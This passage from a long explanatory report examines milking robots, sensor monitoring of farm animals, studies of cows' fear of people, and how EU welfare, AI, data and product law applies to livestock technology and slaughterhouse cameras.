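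A large company could run a much better trial at little extra cost. Muyuan, for example, could choose six of its 13 buildings in Zhengzhou at random, install a new system in those first, and keep the number of pigs and staff in each building constant. It would compare deaths, days of antibiotic treatment and lung damage at slaughter across all 13. To test the intensification argument, it would then let managers set pig and staff numbers as they liked, and publish how many pigs each building held a year later.

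## Milking robots and the farmer's relation to the cow

Nobody knows each bird in a shed of 20,000 broilers, with or without cameras. But on a dairy farm with an ordinary milking parlour, someone cleans each cow's udder and attaches the milking cups two or three times a day. A milking robot ends that contact. Critics worry that the farmer will know the cow only through data on a screen, while some farmers who have bought robots say they now get on better with their cows.

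### What the robot does

Most milking robots are a single stall with a mechanical arm. A visit usually goes like this:

1. A cow walks in when she likes, drawn by concentrate, a rich feed that she gets there in small portions.
2. A reader picks up her radio tag and identifies her.
3. Software checks the time since her last milking, along with other information about her, to determine whether she is due. If she isn't, the gate opens and she walks out.
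4. If she is due, brushes or a cup clean her teats. Lasers or cameras locate them, and the arm attaches the milking cups.
5. Sensors measure the milk, which is where mastitis alarms come from. The machine then sprays the teats with disinfectant and lets her go.

The farmer reads a list of exceptions on a computer or phone, such as cows that have odd milk or haven't come for milking. Goldsmith explains in *Encouraging Voluntary Visits in Automatic Milking Systems* that farmers call the cows that don't come by themselves "fetch cows" because somebody has to go and get them. Business Wales' *Robotic milking and cattle welfare* reports that yields rise by 2% to 12%, mostly because cows are milked more than twice a day.

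### How free is her choice?

The industry promotes robotic milking as voluntary and close to nature, according to *Developing 'Smart' Dairy Farming Responsive to Farmers and Consumer-Citizens*, a 2022 review. The review cites critics who argue that the system trains and manipulates cows to serve production.

Both descriptions have some truth in them. *Dairy farming technologies and the agency of cows* (2024), by Kramer and Bovenkerk, draws on visits to ten Dutch dairy farms and a cow sanctuary between September 2022 and April 2023. In the ordinary parlours, farmers drove the cows into a waiting area, usually with a moving fence behind them that could give electric shocks. Most farmers switched the current on only about once a month, because the cows had learned to move at the buzz that came before the fence. Cows on robot farms avoid this routine, but the robots typically have a probe that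 can shock a cow who lingers after milking, and some barns have "directed traffic", a layout meant to force cows to visit the robot. One farmer regularly drove a cow to the robot because the cow never went on her own.

Other cows restrict her choice too. Bach (2018), in *Adapting Current Practices for AMS*, reports that low-ranking cows spend longer in the waiting area than dominant ones and typically go to the robot less often. Bad encounters there may also discourage them from returning. Tuyttens and colleagues add that some cows find learning the system stressful, and that a farmer may remove a cow who doesn't learn quickly. Robots milk one cow at a time, which disturbs cows' tendency to do things together. They also encourage farms to keep cows indoors.

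It is also unclear why the cow goes to the robot. She may want relief from a full udder, or only the concentrate. A farm could find out by offering the same feed elsewhere and seeing how often she still went to the robot. If she stopped going, she would have been accepting milking to get the feed, although she would still have chosen when to be milked.

Cows on large farms may lose even that choice. *Effects of Pre-Milking Waiting Time and Selection Behavior in Cows* (Zheng, 2025) describes a DeLaval system in which robots milk groups of cows at set times. The system saves labour and suits larger herds, but the cows no longer decide when to be milked. If robots do encourage farms to grow, such systems could become common.

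### The objectification argument

Objectification means treating a being as a thing with no standpoint of its own. A farmer can do this through attitude, by thinking of a cow as equipment. A farming system can also do it whatever the farmer's attitude, by fitting every part of the cow's life to production. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed several ways of objectifying a person, including owning them, using them as a tool, treating them as interchangeable with others and ignoring their feelings. Farmers owned cows and replaced one with another long before anyone fitted a sensor, so the argument against monitoring is that it may make objectification worse:

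1. A farmer who sees, hears and touches a cow every day finds it hard to regard her as a thing, because she responds.
2. Monitoring replaces some of this contact with numbers that the farmer can read without entering the barn.
3. The numbers mostly concern yield, cost and health, and leave out the cow's own experience and temperament.
4. Dairies, feed companies and other buyers or suppliers may also use the data to press farmers to meet standards, which leaves less room to make an exception for one cow.
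5. The farmer therefore comes to regard her as a set of values to control.

The argument draws on care ethics, which judges conduct by how well people look after those who depend on them. Care in this sense requires attention and a willingness to respond. Sensors can support both, for example by alerting a farmer to a cow in pain, so the more careful critics argue that whether monitoring objectifies animals depends on how much care a farm builds into its use of the technology.

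Nearly every step is a claim about what happens on farms, which researchers can test. The first step has some support. Tuyttens and colleagues cite an experiment in which two hours of training chickens with a clicker greatly changed students' opinions of the birds' intelligence, personality and feelings. But those students were new to chickens, and farmers who have milked cows for thirty years may keep their attitude toward the cows after giving up the milking.

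A farmer who grows emotionally distant from the cows after installing milking robots may be responding to a new barn or a larger herd rather than to the robots. *From Naturalness to Environmental Control*, a 2024 study of a small group of Brazilian farmers, linked emotionally distant relations with cows to the move from pasture into confinement.

Even if all five steps are true, the conclusion that farmers should avoid this way of thinking still needs a moral premise. One possible premise is that farmers who think this way give their cows worse care, which can also be tested. Another, which is harder to defend, is that the attitude wrongs a cow even when her care is excellent.

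### A duty that a machine cannot discharge

*Precision Livestock Farming and Farmers' Duties to Livestock* (Werkheiser, 2018) argues that when farmers buy or breed animals that can't survive alone, they take on a duty to attend to them personally. Werkheiser accepts that monitoring may improve animals' lives, and that animals that rarely meet people may even benefit from less contact, since people frighten them.

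Werkheiser compares this duty to a parent's. A parent who left a child to sensors, algorithms and climate controls would seem a poor one, partly because the child needs attention and partly because the parent would lack the right caring attitude. Similarly, a farmer who leaves the cows to a monitoring system fails in a duty even if the system looks after them equally well or better.

On this view, both the farmer and the cow lose something. If personal attention to animals is part of what makes someone a farmer, a farmer who no longer gives it loses an identity as well as a task. On an ordinary large farm, a cow is treated as one of many identical units. Monitoring software can tell her apart from the others, but Werkheiser calls the result "differentiated, but not individualized", because there is still no person who knows her.

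The comparison with parents works best for the child's need for attention. A child who never sees its parents suffers, but a cow's closest companions are other cows, and she may not mind who or what feeds her. If so, the duty would have to rest on the caring attitude alone. Parents also leave a lot to teachers and nurses without failing their children. Werkheiser allows for this, and says that a small farm could use sensors as parents use a baby monitor, in addition to their usual care. The main problem seems to be farms too big for anyone to know the animals, and Werkheiser ends by doubting that such farms can be reconciled with good farming, with or without the technology.

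Werkheiser raises the objection that farmers send their animals to slaughter, which parents don't do to their children, and replies that farmers at least owe their animals care while they are alive.

Werkheiser also has the practical worry that experienced stockpeople may respond to signs they couldn't describe, or would be embarrassed to describe to an engineer, such as a cow "looking sad". Engineers can't design software to detect signs that nobody reports. Researchers could test this by asking a good stockperson to pick out the cows that seem unwell each morning and comparing those choices with the software's list. A vet who has seen neither list would then examine the cows on either list, plus some on neither.

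### Are robot-milked cows more afraid of people?

If less contact damaged the relationship, cows might become warier of people. In *Transitioning from conventional to automatic milking*, Wildridge, Thomson and colleagues (2020) visited five Australian farms twice, a year apart, before and after the switch to milking robots. On each visit, they recorded all contact between farmers and cows for three days, then walked up to a sample of cows and measured how close they could get. Four farms kept their cows on pasture and one kept them indoors, according to Farmonline's *Robot helpers calm cows*.

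The farmers spent much less time with the cows after switching to milking robots, yet the cows let people come closer. Farmers Weekly's *Cows milked by robots are calmer, research suggests* reported that the cows were also less likely to run past the farmer at a gate. Wildridge suggests that cows may not enjoy milking, so once people stop doing it, cows associate them mostly with food. The calmer cows took more effort to move.

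The study had no comparison group of farms that kept their parlours over the same year, so some of the change may have had other causes. DeLaval, which sells milking robots, helped fund the study. Farmers Weekly also says that the cows preferred robots, but in the tests it describes, the cows could not choose between robots and parlours.

A German study, *Human and farm influences on dairy cows' responsiveness towards humans* (Ebinghaus, Ivemeyer and Knierim, 2018), had less encouraging results. It tested cows on 32 farms between December 2014 and March 2016. A stranger approached each cow at the feeding place, and a tester then stroked her, released her from the feeding gate and, for some cows, scored her body language. In a fishbone parlour, cows stand at an angle beside one another. In a tandem parlour, they stand in separate stalls, nose to tail.

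| Average of the farms' results | Robot (9 farms) | Fishbone (19 farms) | Tandem (4 farms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which a typical cow moved away | 28 cm | 18 cm | 6 cm |
| Cows that let the stranger touch them | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| Cows that reacted fearfully to stroking | 30% | 32% | 29% |
| Cows that reacted fearfully on release | 29% | 26% | 20% |
| Body-language score (higher means more fearful) | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.80 |

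Only the differences in body language were statistically significant. After Ebinghaus and colleagues allowed for other factors, tandem herds were still calmer than robot herds but fishbone herds were not. Results from four tandem farms are weak grounds for recommending tandem parlours.

The people on the farm mattered more consistently. Cows were calmer where staff enjoyed contact with them or thought it important. On farms where staff could identify each cow, a typical cow moved away when a person was 14 cm away, compared with 27 cm on other farms. This fits the idea that knowing cows individually is good for them, although calm cows may also be easier to get to know.

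*Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany*, a 2024 study also of 32 farms, found no significant difference in overall welfare between highly automated farms and those without automation. More automated farms scored better on the human–animal relationship. Both German studies compared different farms at one point in time, so neither shows how a robot affects a herd. The Australian study followed the same farms through the change and found less fear. The evidence gives little support to the prediction that robots make cows afraid of people.

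### Who still holds the needle?

Tuyttens and colleagues predict that automation will leave farmers with the jobs cows find unpleasant. Machines can take over feeding, milking and watching, which cows experience as neutral or positive, but people still have to vaccinate cows, carry out painful procedures and move them around. The cows would then learn to associate people with pain and force.

Wildridge's explanation assumes the reverse, that milking was the unpleasant part and feeding was left to the farmer. Both could be right, depending on what a farm automates. Several of the Dutch farms that Kramer and Bovenkerk visited also had robots to distribute feed or push it within reach. In the German study, herds that got at least some concentrate by hand showed calmer body language. A farmer who automates both milking and feeding may therefore lose the benefit that Wildridge describes, and each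 fetch cow is another reluctant animal that someone has to drive. A study like Wildridge's on farms that also automate feeding would test this.

DeLaval, which sells milking robots, studied animal welfare on large robotic farms between 2020 and 2022 and concluded that contact with people was critical, as The Cattle Site's *Human interaction critical for animal welfare on robotic farms* (2023) reported. The company has little to gain from exaggerating the need for staff, though it can also use the finding to blame poor results on how staff behave.

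### What farmers gain and lose

Farmers with milking robots are generally pleased with them. Trevor DeVries of the University of Guelph reported that Canadian owners rated the improvement in their quality of life at 4.5 out of 5, according to Dairy Herd Management's *Why Dairy Producers Say Robotic Milking is the Key to Quality of Life*. Owners no longer have to get up at four to milk, and can go to a child's school event. These ratings may leave out farmers who gave up on robots or sold the farm.

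Milking robots may not reduce total work much. Straete and Vik (2017) cite one review that found a reduction in labour of up to 18%, a study that found little difference, and another that found farmers' work changed more than it shrank. DeVries describes a shift from labourer to data analyst, in which farmers gain one skill and possibly lose another. *Some attributes of pasture-based systems as they relate to dairy cow welfare*, a 2026 review, warns that new technology may reduce workers' ability to observe and understand animals. Tuyttens and colleagues share this concern, because a farmer who can no longer recognise a sick cow will miss her when the system fails. They add that interest in animals seems to be a fairly stable trait, so robots may change who goes into dairy farming more than they change the people already there.

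Suzanne Owen, who has two milking robots and 120 cows in south-east England, told South East Farmer that if anything she now spends more time with her cows, and that the relationship is "more constructive". Milking used to mean standing in a cold pit looking at feet and udders. Now she looks for the odd cow who hasn't been to the robot, or checks one that the app has flagged. Her account of better work is believable, but she is judging her own investment, and nobody measured how much time she spends with the cows.

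### The cow who never makes the list

Owen's description also suggests a reply to the objectification argument. In a large herd, nobody knows every cow, and an alert can bring a quiet, low-ranking animal to the farmer's attention. On a farm with 1,000 cows, the alternative to the screen is a worker walking past several hundred animals, rather than the farmer in the critics' comparison, who knows forty cows by name.

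Live camera images may do more for the farmer's relationship with the cow than lists of figures, since they also show the cows that are doing fine. *Covalence in Cow-veillance* examines how watching these images on a phone or computer changes farmers' experience of their cows, and treats the images as encounters in their own right. It draws on interviews with 15 farmers and hundreds of hours of observation on five French and British dairy farms in 2022 and 2023.

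A milking robot's exception list leaves out cows that trigger no alerts. Kramer and Bovenkerk found that sensor data influenced when and why farmers went into the shed, and so which cows they met. Tuyttens and colleagues fear that animals without alerts will become an anonymous group that seems to deserve less concern. Suppose a farmer with 120 cows checks ten from the list each day. If every cow were equally likely to appear, each would get a visit about every 12 days. But if the same 30 cows caused all the alerts, the other 90 would get no visits from these checks. In a parlour, where cows are milked twice a day, each would have met a person 14 times a week.

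A simple change to the software would let farmers get to know more of the herd. If they log their visits, the software could flag any cow that nobody has looked at for a month.

### What Australians told researchers

*A Step Too Far?* (Travers, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) examines how the public feels about robots coming between people and farm animals. It draws on two sets of discussions from a larger project. In 2023, 67 people discussed invented scenarios about automated poultry farming and fruit and vegetable growing in 12 online groups, each lasting 90 minutes. In 2025, two community juries with 23 members in all met in Melbourne and Mildura. The jurors watched presentations by five experts, questioned them, and then deliberated without a facilitator on when full automation of farms would be acceptable.

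Most participants wanted people to keep overseeing the animals and to remain responsible for them. One asked who would guarantee humane treatment if a robot isn't accountable. Many valued the "human touch", meaning a farmer's intuition about how an animal feels, and several wanted animals to have a natural life. But one participant with farm experience had known workers who kicked chickens that pecked them, and pointed out that a robot wouldn't do that. A few cared mainly about the price and quality of food.

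Travers and colleagues conclude that the Australian public would probably reject farms without people but might accept robots under human oversight. That is a lot to infer from 90 people, though their views were fairly consistent across both formats. The project wasn't designed to study relations between people and animals, and most jurors had an interest in agriculture. The discussions are weak evidence on milking robots because the animal scenario was about poultry. Attitudes might well differ for cows, since one farm worker admitted it was harder to feel empathy for chickens.

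### Can an animal be wronged without noticing?

A facilitator suggested to the Mildura jury that chickens might not care whether a human or a robot looks after them. One juror agreed, but replied that "we might care", because someone has to take responsibility. The exchange raises the question of whether treating a cow as data wrongs her if she never notices, which no measurement of fear or health can settle.

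The best argument that a cow can be wronged without noticing starts with people. Suppose a carer secretly sells videos of a patient, who never finds out and whose care doesn't suffer. Most of us would say that the carer has wronged the patient, so a wrong doesn't have to be felt. Kramer and Bovenkerk describe a similar view of animals, on which an agent with its own perspective on life deserves respect apart from its welfare. A cow has wants and acts on them. Anyone who thinks that a cow has to notice a wrong, when the patient doesn't, needs to explain the difference.

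The best reply is that the patient and the cow have different interests. The patient has an interest in privacy and in what others think, and the videos damage both, whether or not the patient knows about them. A cow has no reputation and no idea of privacy. If her feed, company and treatment are exactly the same, her life goes no better or worse because the farmer thinks of her as a number. The farmer's callousness may still be a fault, and it may be what the juror cared about, but it would be a fault of character that doesn't wrong the cow.

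The reply is convincing if the cow really is treated the same. Often she won't be, because a farmer's attitude influences whether an old lame cow gets care or goes to slaughter. She can also be worse off without noticing that anything is missing, like a pig that has never had straw. In both cases an ordinary interest of hers is at stake, so the objection no longer depends on the harder premise.

Anyone who still thinks the attitude alone wrongs the cow has to apply that principle well beyond robots. Farmers recorded cows' numbers and yields in notebooks long before cows wore collars, and they still sell cows for slaughter when yields fall. Slaughtering a cow uses her as a means far more completely than tracking her in a spreadsheet does, and it would continue even if every farm went back to milking by hand.

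## What the law requires

A 1998 EU directive requires keepers to inspect farm animals at least once a day if the animals' welfare depends on frequent human attention, which covers practically every housed animal. Keepers must also care for a sick or injured animal without delay, and get a vet's advice if it doesn't respond to that care. Other directives require two inspections a day for housed calves and for broilers.

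England kept similar rules after Britain left the EU. Its 2007 regulations on farmed animals require a thorough daily inspection to check that the animals are in a state of well-being.

### Can a sensor do the inspecting?

None of these rules mentions sensors as a way of inspecting animals, and their wording suggests that a sensor alone would not be enough. The directives on laying hens and calves require the owner or another responsible person to inspect the animals. The 1998 directive requires enough light to inspect the animals thoroughly at any time, which assumes that a person will look at them. Lawmakers evidently thought of machines as something for keepers to inspect, since the same directive requires keepers to check automatic equipment every day if the animals' health depends on it.

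A farmer with pigs or dairy cows could reply that the 1998 directive doesn't specify who must do the inspecting. That argument is stronger for someone who watches the animals on live video than for someone who reads a list of alerts, because the person watching video also sees the animals that triggered no alert. But nobody can smell ammonia or feel a hot udder through a screen, so a European farmer would still have to inspect the cows that NC State's staff can skip.

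The duty is hardest to follow literally in a broiler house. At one second per bird, a keeper with 20,000 birds would need about five and a half hours for one round and 11 hours for the two that the law requires. In practice, keepers walk through and look for birds that stand out. A flock camera could show them where to look, but it couldn't replace the walk, because keepers must treat or immediately cull any bird likely to suffer from serious difficulty in walking, and the camera can't identify those birds.

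Monitoring may also affect whether a farmer is guilty of an offence. Under England's Animal Welfare Act 2006, a person commits an offence by causing an animal unnecessary suffering, including by failing to act, if they knew or ought reasonably to have known that the animal would probably suffer. An alert makes it harder to claim ignorance. The Kentucky farmers in Eckelkamp and Bewley's study left nearly 19,000 alerts unchecked in a year. If they had farmed in England, a prosecutor could have used any of those alerts as evidence if the cow was really ill, although the farmers could have answered that many alerts were false.

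### Whom the AI Act protects

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) aims to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A system can be high-risk if it has a listed use, such as hiring, education or policing. It can also be high-risk if it is a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product.

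A lameness camera or a mastitis alarm normally fits neither description. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component by the danger to "persons or property". Its introductory text excludes systems that only optimise performance, save labour or add convenience. So if a camera scores a lame cow as sound, its maker has no duty under the Act to investigate or report the error.

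Software that diagnosed mastitis in a woman would count as a medical device, would generally need an outside assessment, and would therefore be high-risk. EU law on medical devices covers only products for humans, so none of this applies to software that diagnoses the same disease in a cow.

Farm animals come closest to protection under the EU AI Act as somebody's property. If an AI system that controls the ventilation in a chicken house lets the birds overheat and die, the dead flock is a loss of property, so the controller might count as a safety component. The Act's definition of a "serious incident", quoted in draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025), includes serious harm to property as well as the death of a person. But only makers of high-risk systems have a duty to report such incidents, and a flock that suffered from the heat but survived might not count as a serious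 loss.

Milking robots are machinery, and the omnibus leaves AI in machinery mainly to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for AI to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. This may help cows, because the Machinery Regulation aims to protect people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals. That wording plausibly covers a cow whose teat the robot's arm injures, but the case is weaker for a cow whose mastitis the robot misses, because the infection, not the machine, harms her.

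| System and error | Likely position under EU law on AI and machinery |
|---|---|
| Camera scores a lame cow as sound | Not high-risk, so no duty concerning the error |
| Robot arm injures a cow | Machinery rules, which mention domestic animals |
| Ventilation software lets a flock overheat | Possibly a safety component, because the flock is property |
| Slaughterhouse software wrongly accuses a worker | Probably high-risk, because it monitors an employee |

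Ordinary farms do have one duty under the Act. Like anyone who uses an AI system professionally, they must help their staff to understand AI. The omnibus weakened this duty, so employers must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of it. They must take into account the people on whom they use the system, but the duty doesn't mention animals. Alarms that only follow a fixed rule, such as GEA's 30% rule for mastitis, probably fall outside the Act altogether because they aren't AI in the legal sense.

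There is a legal argument that lawmakers should have considered animals. The EU's treaties describe animals as sentient beings and require the Union to pay full regard to their welfare when it makes policy on agriculture, research and the internal market. The AI Act and the omnibus both rest on the treaty power over the internal market. A general law on AI could reasonably leave animals to farm law if farm law required anyone to test whether a welfare monitor works, but the directives on inspection don't.

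Farmers get little help from product law either. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it excludes damage to property used only for work, so a farmer whose cow dies after the software fails to raise an alarm will usually have to rely on the contract with the seller. Any compensation would be for the cow's value, regardless of her pain.

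### What the Livestock Strategy promises

The European Commission's *EU strategy on livestock*, published on 7 July 2026, supports the development and uptake of sensors, robotics, early-warning systems and precision livestock farming. It also asks member states to speed up investment in rural internet connections so that farmers can manage animals remotely, and suggests digital consultations where rural vets are scarce.

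The strategy includes these tools under resilience, meaning the sector's ability to withstand disease, drought and labour shortages. The European Commission's summary of the strategy instead emphasises digital technologies that "improve animal health and welfare". A cough monitor that catches an outbreak early would serve both aims, while a boredom monitor could improve welfare but would do little for resilience. The passage on technology supports these tools without setting conditions on space or staffing, so it does not address the worry that farms will spend the savings on more animals.

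The Commission expects higher welfare to improve economic results "provided that welfare gains translate into measurable health, productivity or premium price benefits", and accepts that this varies by sector. This is more cautious than Berckmans's view that welfare and efficiency rise together.

The strategy is more specific about welfare law. The Commission intended to propose new rules for laying hens and broilers by the end of 2026. These would phase out cages, introduce "practical on-farm welfare indicators", end the systematic killing of male chicks and set equivalent requirements for imports. A proposal on pigs, including a move from crates to pens, is due by the middle of 2027.

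The Commission's choice of indicators could give monitoring a legal role for the first time. Deaths and ammonia are easy to record automatically. Keel (breastbone) fractures are common and painful in hens, but people usually find them by feeling the bird or taking an X-ray, so a rule limited to what sensors can already measure would leave them out.

The Commission is also developing a voluntary "sustainability compass", which farmers could use to show buyers their results on welfare, emissions and other matters. It describes this as a gradual move from judging farms by requirements to judging them by results. For animals, that would make the choice of measure much more important. A requirement to provide straw helps a pig whether or not anyone can measure its mood. If a farm reported only growth and mortality, it could get good results from bare pens.

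### The promise to end cages

End the Cage Age, a European citizens' initiative, gathered about 1.4 million signatures for a ban on cages for several kinds of farm animal. In June 2021 the European Commission announced that it would propose such a ban by the end of 2023. It missed that date. In February 2024 it told the organisers that it still intended to act but gave no new timetable, and they sued the Commission.

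On 25 November 2026 the General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty, according to the court's press release *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026). The court reasoned that as long as the Commission intends to act on an initiative, it must give a timeline and replace it when it expires. Otherwise citizens can't take an informed part in the debate and the European Parliament can't assess progress. The court rejected the organisers' claim to see the Commission's file. Either side may appeal on points of law to the higher Court of Justice.

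The court reasoned entirely from the rights of citizens and did not order a ban, though campaigners called the ruling a historic victory for animals. In *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy points out that the duty lasts only while the Commission intends to act. The institute also fears that the Commission will be slower to make promises in response to future initiatives.

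The Commission had not published the proposal on hens and broilers when the court ruled. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) said publication was expected on 9 December and described a leaked draft that could still change. Under the draft, new or refurbished hen houses would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect. Existing cage farms would have 12 years, or until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. About 135 million hens, just over a third of the EU's flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025. Hens usually go to slaughter at around a year and a half, so a cage in use until the deadline would hold roughly nine more flocks.

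The leaked draft's estimated cost looks small, at about 0.3 euro cents per egg. A third of that is for ending the killing of male chicks, and the draft estimates that shop prices would rise by about half a percent. Farmers would still have to pay for the new housing before they sold any of the eggs, and they worry about cheaper imports from caged hens. Animal Equality's *Geleakter Gesetzesentwurf* (2026) reports that the draft allows exemptions from the import requirements. If importers could use them widely, some caged egg production would move abroad.

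According to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026), the Commission has no timetable for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail. The institute noted in early November that the Commission's 2027 work programme doesn't mention the revision for hens, broilers or pigs. The omission matters little for hens if their proposal appears in 2026, but it is a worse sign for pigs, whose proposal is due in 2027.

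### Who may see the data

Collars and barn cameras produce records that could show how an animal has lived from day to day, while an official inspector may see a given farm only once in several years. Access to those records could therefore matter more to enforcement than another visit, but the law gives different people very different rights to see them.

| Who | What they can see under EU law |
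|---|---|
| Farmer | The readings that the farm's devices produce, though not necessarily the scores that the seller's software derives from them |
| Seller | The readings, for uses that the contract with the farmer allows |
| Supermarket | Only what the farmer or seller agrees to share |
| Official inspector | The farm's computer systems, as far as an official check requires |
| Public | No general right to a farm's readings |

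The rights of farmers and sellers come from the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It lets farmers pass readings on to others, such as a vet or a rival company, but it excludes information that a company infers with its own complex algorithms. So a farmer may have a right to the record of how many minutes a cow chewed, but not to the health score that set off the alert. The Data Act doesn't apply in Britain, where farmers depend more on their contracts. Inspectors' powers in the EU come from a 2017 regulation on official controls.

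A supermarket can get much more data than the law entitles it to, because it can make sharing that data a condition of buying the milk. Marks & Spencer's camera rollout shows that a buyer can bring monitoring onto farms even when the law doesn't require it.

EU law already requires farmers who keep broilers above the basic density limit to send the flock's daily death rates to the slaughterhouse with the birds. An official vet there also checks the birds for signs of poor conditions, such as unusual levels of skin damage, so the vet doesn't have to rely on the farmer's records alone. If the results suggest poor welfare, the vet must inform both the farmer and the authorities.

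Wider access to monitoring data would help enforcement. An inspector could use alert logs to see how long a lame cow had waited for treatment. Access would also make labels less misleading. The code on an EU egg shows whether the hen lived in a cage, in a barn, outdoors or on an organic farm, but not how many hens in that flock died. A supermarket that advertises a comfort score should be willing to let outsiders check it.

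Farmers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A farm is often also a home, and barn cameras film the family and the workers along with the cows. Records can lead to prosecution, or to a cut in EU subsidies, which depend partly on compliance with welfare rules. This leaves a farmer with sensors more exposed than a neighbour who treats animals worse but records nothing. Buyers may also drop a farm when its scores fall but not pay more when they rise.

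The objection about exposure matters most for the animals because it gives farmers a reason not to look for problems. Inspectors could reduce this by focusing less on how many lame cows a farm finds and more on how long each one waits for treatment. A farm that found 40 lame cows and treated them within two days would then look better than one that found five and treated them after a month. Farms with no records should get more inspections, since otherwise the safest choice for a bad farmer would be not to buy a monitoring system.

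### Cameras that watch the people

Slaughterhouse cameras mostly monitor the people who handle the animals. Since 2018, English law has required slaughterhouses to have cameras wherever live animals are present, keep the footage for 90 days, and show it to official vets and inspectors. Spain adopted a similar requirement in 2022. Neither country requires cameras on the farms where the animals spend nearly all their lives.

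Slaughterhouse footage doesn't help if nobody watches it. In the Netherlands, the consultancy Deloitte developed a system called AI4Animals with advice from Eyes on Animals, a welfare group. The software scans a slaughterhouse's footage for clips that may show a problem, such as rough handling. The plant's own staff then review the clips and decide what happened and whether to act.

Software that flags footage for review could be valuable. Suppose a plant records 80 hours of footage a day, containing 20 incidents of rough handling, and its welfare officer has half an hour to review it. If the officer watched half an hour at random, they would see an incident about once every eight days. If software flagged 12 of the 20 incidents along with 60 harmless clips, and every clip lasted 20 seconds, the officer could watch them all in 24 minutes and see 12 incidents a day. Only one clip in six would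 show anything wrong, but a mistaken flag takes only a few seconds to check, and nobody has to handle an animal to do it.

The reference standard is also firmer than on a farm. The officer can replay a clip to see whether a worker hit a pig, and can call the blow a breach without knowing how much it hurt. The clips would not include a pig that was terrified even though everyone handled it correctly. They would also leave out the eight incidents the software missed, so the officer should spend the remaining six minutes on random footage that the software did not flag.

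Workers can explain themselves and object, and the law gives them ways to do so. Footage of a recognisable worker is personal data under EU privacy law. The AI Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, so a slaughterhouse system that did this would have to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. Employers would have to tell workers and their representatives before using it. The Act also bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, but the same camera may lawfully be used to estimate a pig's fear.

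Workers have reason to worry that managers will also use the footage for things like timing breaks or finding grounds to dismiss someone. Blurring faces would help, although colleagues may still recognise one another. Workers may also be blamed for conditions they didn't choose. If the line moves too fast for a worker to wait when a pig balks, the clip shows the worker hitting the pig but not the manager who set the speed. A fair review would record the line speed and the number of staff with each clip. This could also protect more pigs if it led managers to slow the line, because that changes how every worker treats them.

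The company runs this review and decides how sensitive the software is. If an official vet saw only the flagged clips, that setting would determine what the vet sees, which is a good reason for the English rule that gives inspectors the footage itself.

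## What welfare scientists and ethicists recommend

A company that sells a lameness camera in the EU has no legal duty to show that it finds lame cows. Most proposals from welfare scientists and ethicists would close that gap. Some would also limit what farms may do with the savings, and a few critics oppose making intensive farming more efficient at all.

### The twelve threats

Tuyttens and colleagues drew up the fullest list of what could go wrong, with twelve threats in four groups, loosely ordered from easiest to hardest to solve.

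| How the harm arises | Threats | Remedies they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, from the equipment or software | Breakdowns; devices that hurt or stress animals; poor testing on new farms; measuring what is easy instead of what matters | Certification, backup plans, long trials, seller liability, disclaimers, manual checks |
| Through the people who use it | Too much or too little trust; less good contact with animals; loss of husbandry skills | Accurate and useful alerts, training, spending some of the saved time with the animals |
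| Through changes in farming | Housing that suits the sensors; more intensive farms | Housing rules based on animals' needs; equipment for small and outdoor farms |
| Through animals' standing in society | Unequal concern for different species; seeing animals as instruments; more consumption of animal products | None |

The last group is the most speculative, as Tuyttens and colleagues acknowledge. They expect farms to base monitoring on an animal's price and size, so that a dairy cow gets her own sensor while a chicken, rabbit or farmed fish is at most included in a group average. People might then care even less about the chicken than they do now.

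They argue that monitoring makes meat cheaper, that more people eat meat when it is cheaper, and that eating it makes them care less about animals. For the last step, they cite an experiment in which half the participants ate a meat snack shortly before a survey and half ate a plant-based one, without knowing that the snack was part of the study. Those who ate meat thought a cow deserved less moral concern, and they chose fewer species from a list of 27 as deserving any. The result is striking, but it covers only survey answers given soon after a snack. Most people who would buy cheaper chicken already eat chicken, so lower prices may not reduce their concern for animals much further.

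### Testing before sale

Welfare scientists agree most on the need for independent testing. Tuyttens and colleagues suggest certifying equipment before it reaches the market, and *AI for One Welfare* recommends that welfare scientists help create certification schemes. In a Scottish policy brief, *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming*, Baxter, Reeves and colleagues (2025) say livestock sensors should meet quality standards similar to those for human wearables. They cite a review that found only 5% of the pig sensor systems on sale had been externally validated.

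Medical devices are a better model than human wearables, hardly any of which seem to have been formally validated either. Baxter and colleagues explain that makers of medical devices generally have to work under a quality management system that a regulator has approved, and that the checks cover the data used as the reference standard. A similar rule for farms would protect the animal that wears the device and the farmer who pays for it. Governments would have to impose it, or farm assurance schemes could accept only certified products. As far as these proposals show, nobody has done either for welfare monitors. The closest thing in Britain is AHDB's statement on lameness detection, which companies are free to ignore.

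The main objection is cost. If an independent trial costs £400,000, a company with 400,000 cows on its system could recover that at £1 a cow. A start-up with 10,000 cows would need £40 a cow, which is three or four years of CattleEye's subscription. Certification could therefore leave the market to a few large firms. Tuyttens and colleagues concede that thorough testing may make a product too expensive to sell, and that a rival who skips it may get ahead. A legal requirement to test would remove the rival's advantage, but a start-up would still have to recover the cost from fewer cows.

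Innovate UK, a public funder, has already paid for research on CattleEye and for Noble Foods' microphones in hen houses, and could make grants for such products conditional on publishing external test results. *AI for One Welfare* also asks welfare scientists to publish high-quality labelled data that anyone can use for training and testing. Shared data would cut costs, though a developer whose camera hangs at a different angle would still need new footage.

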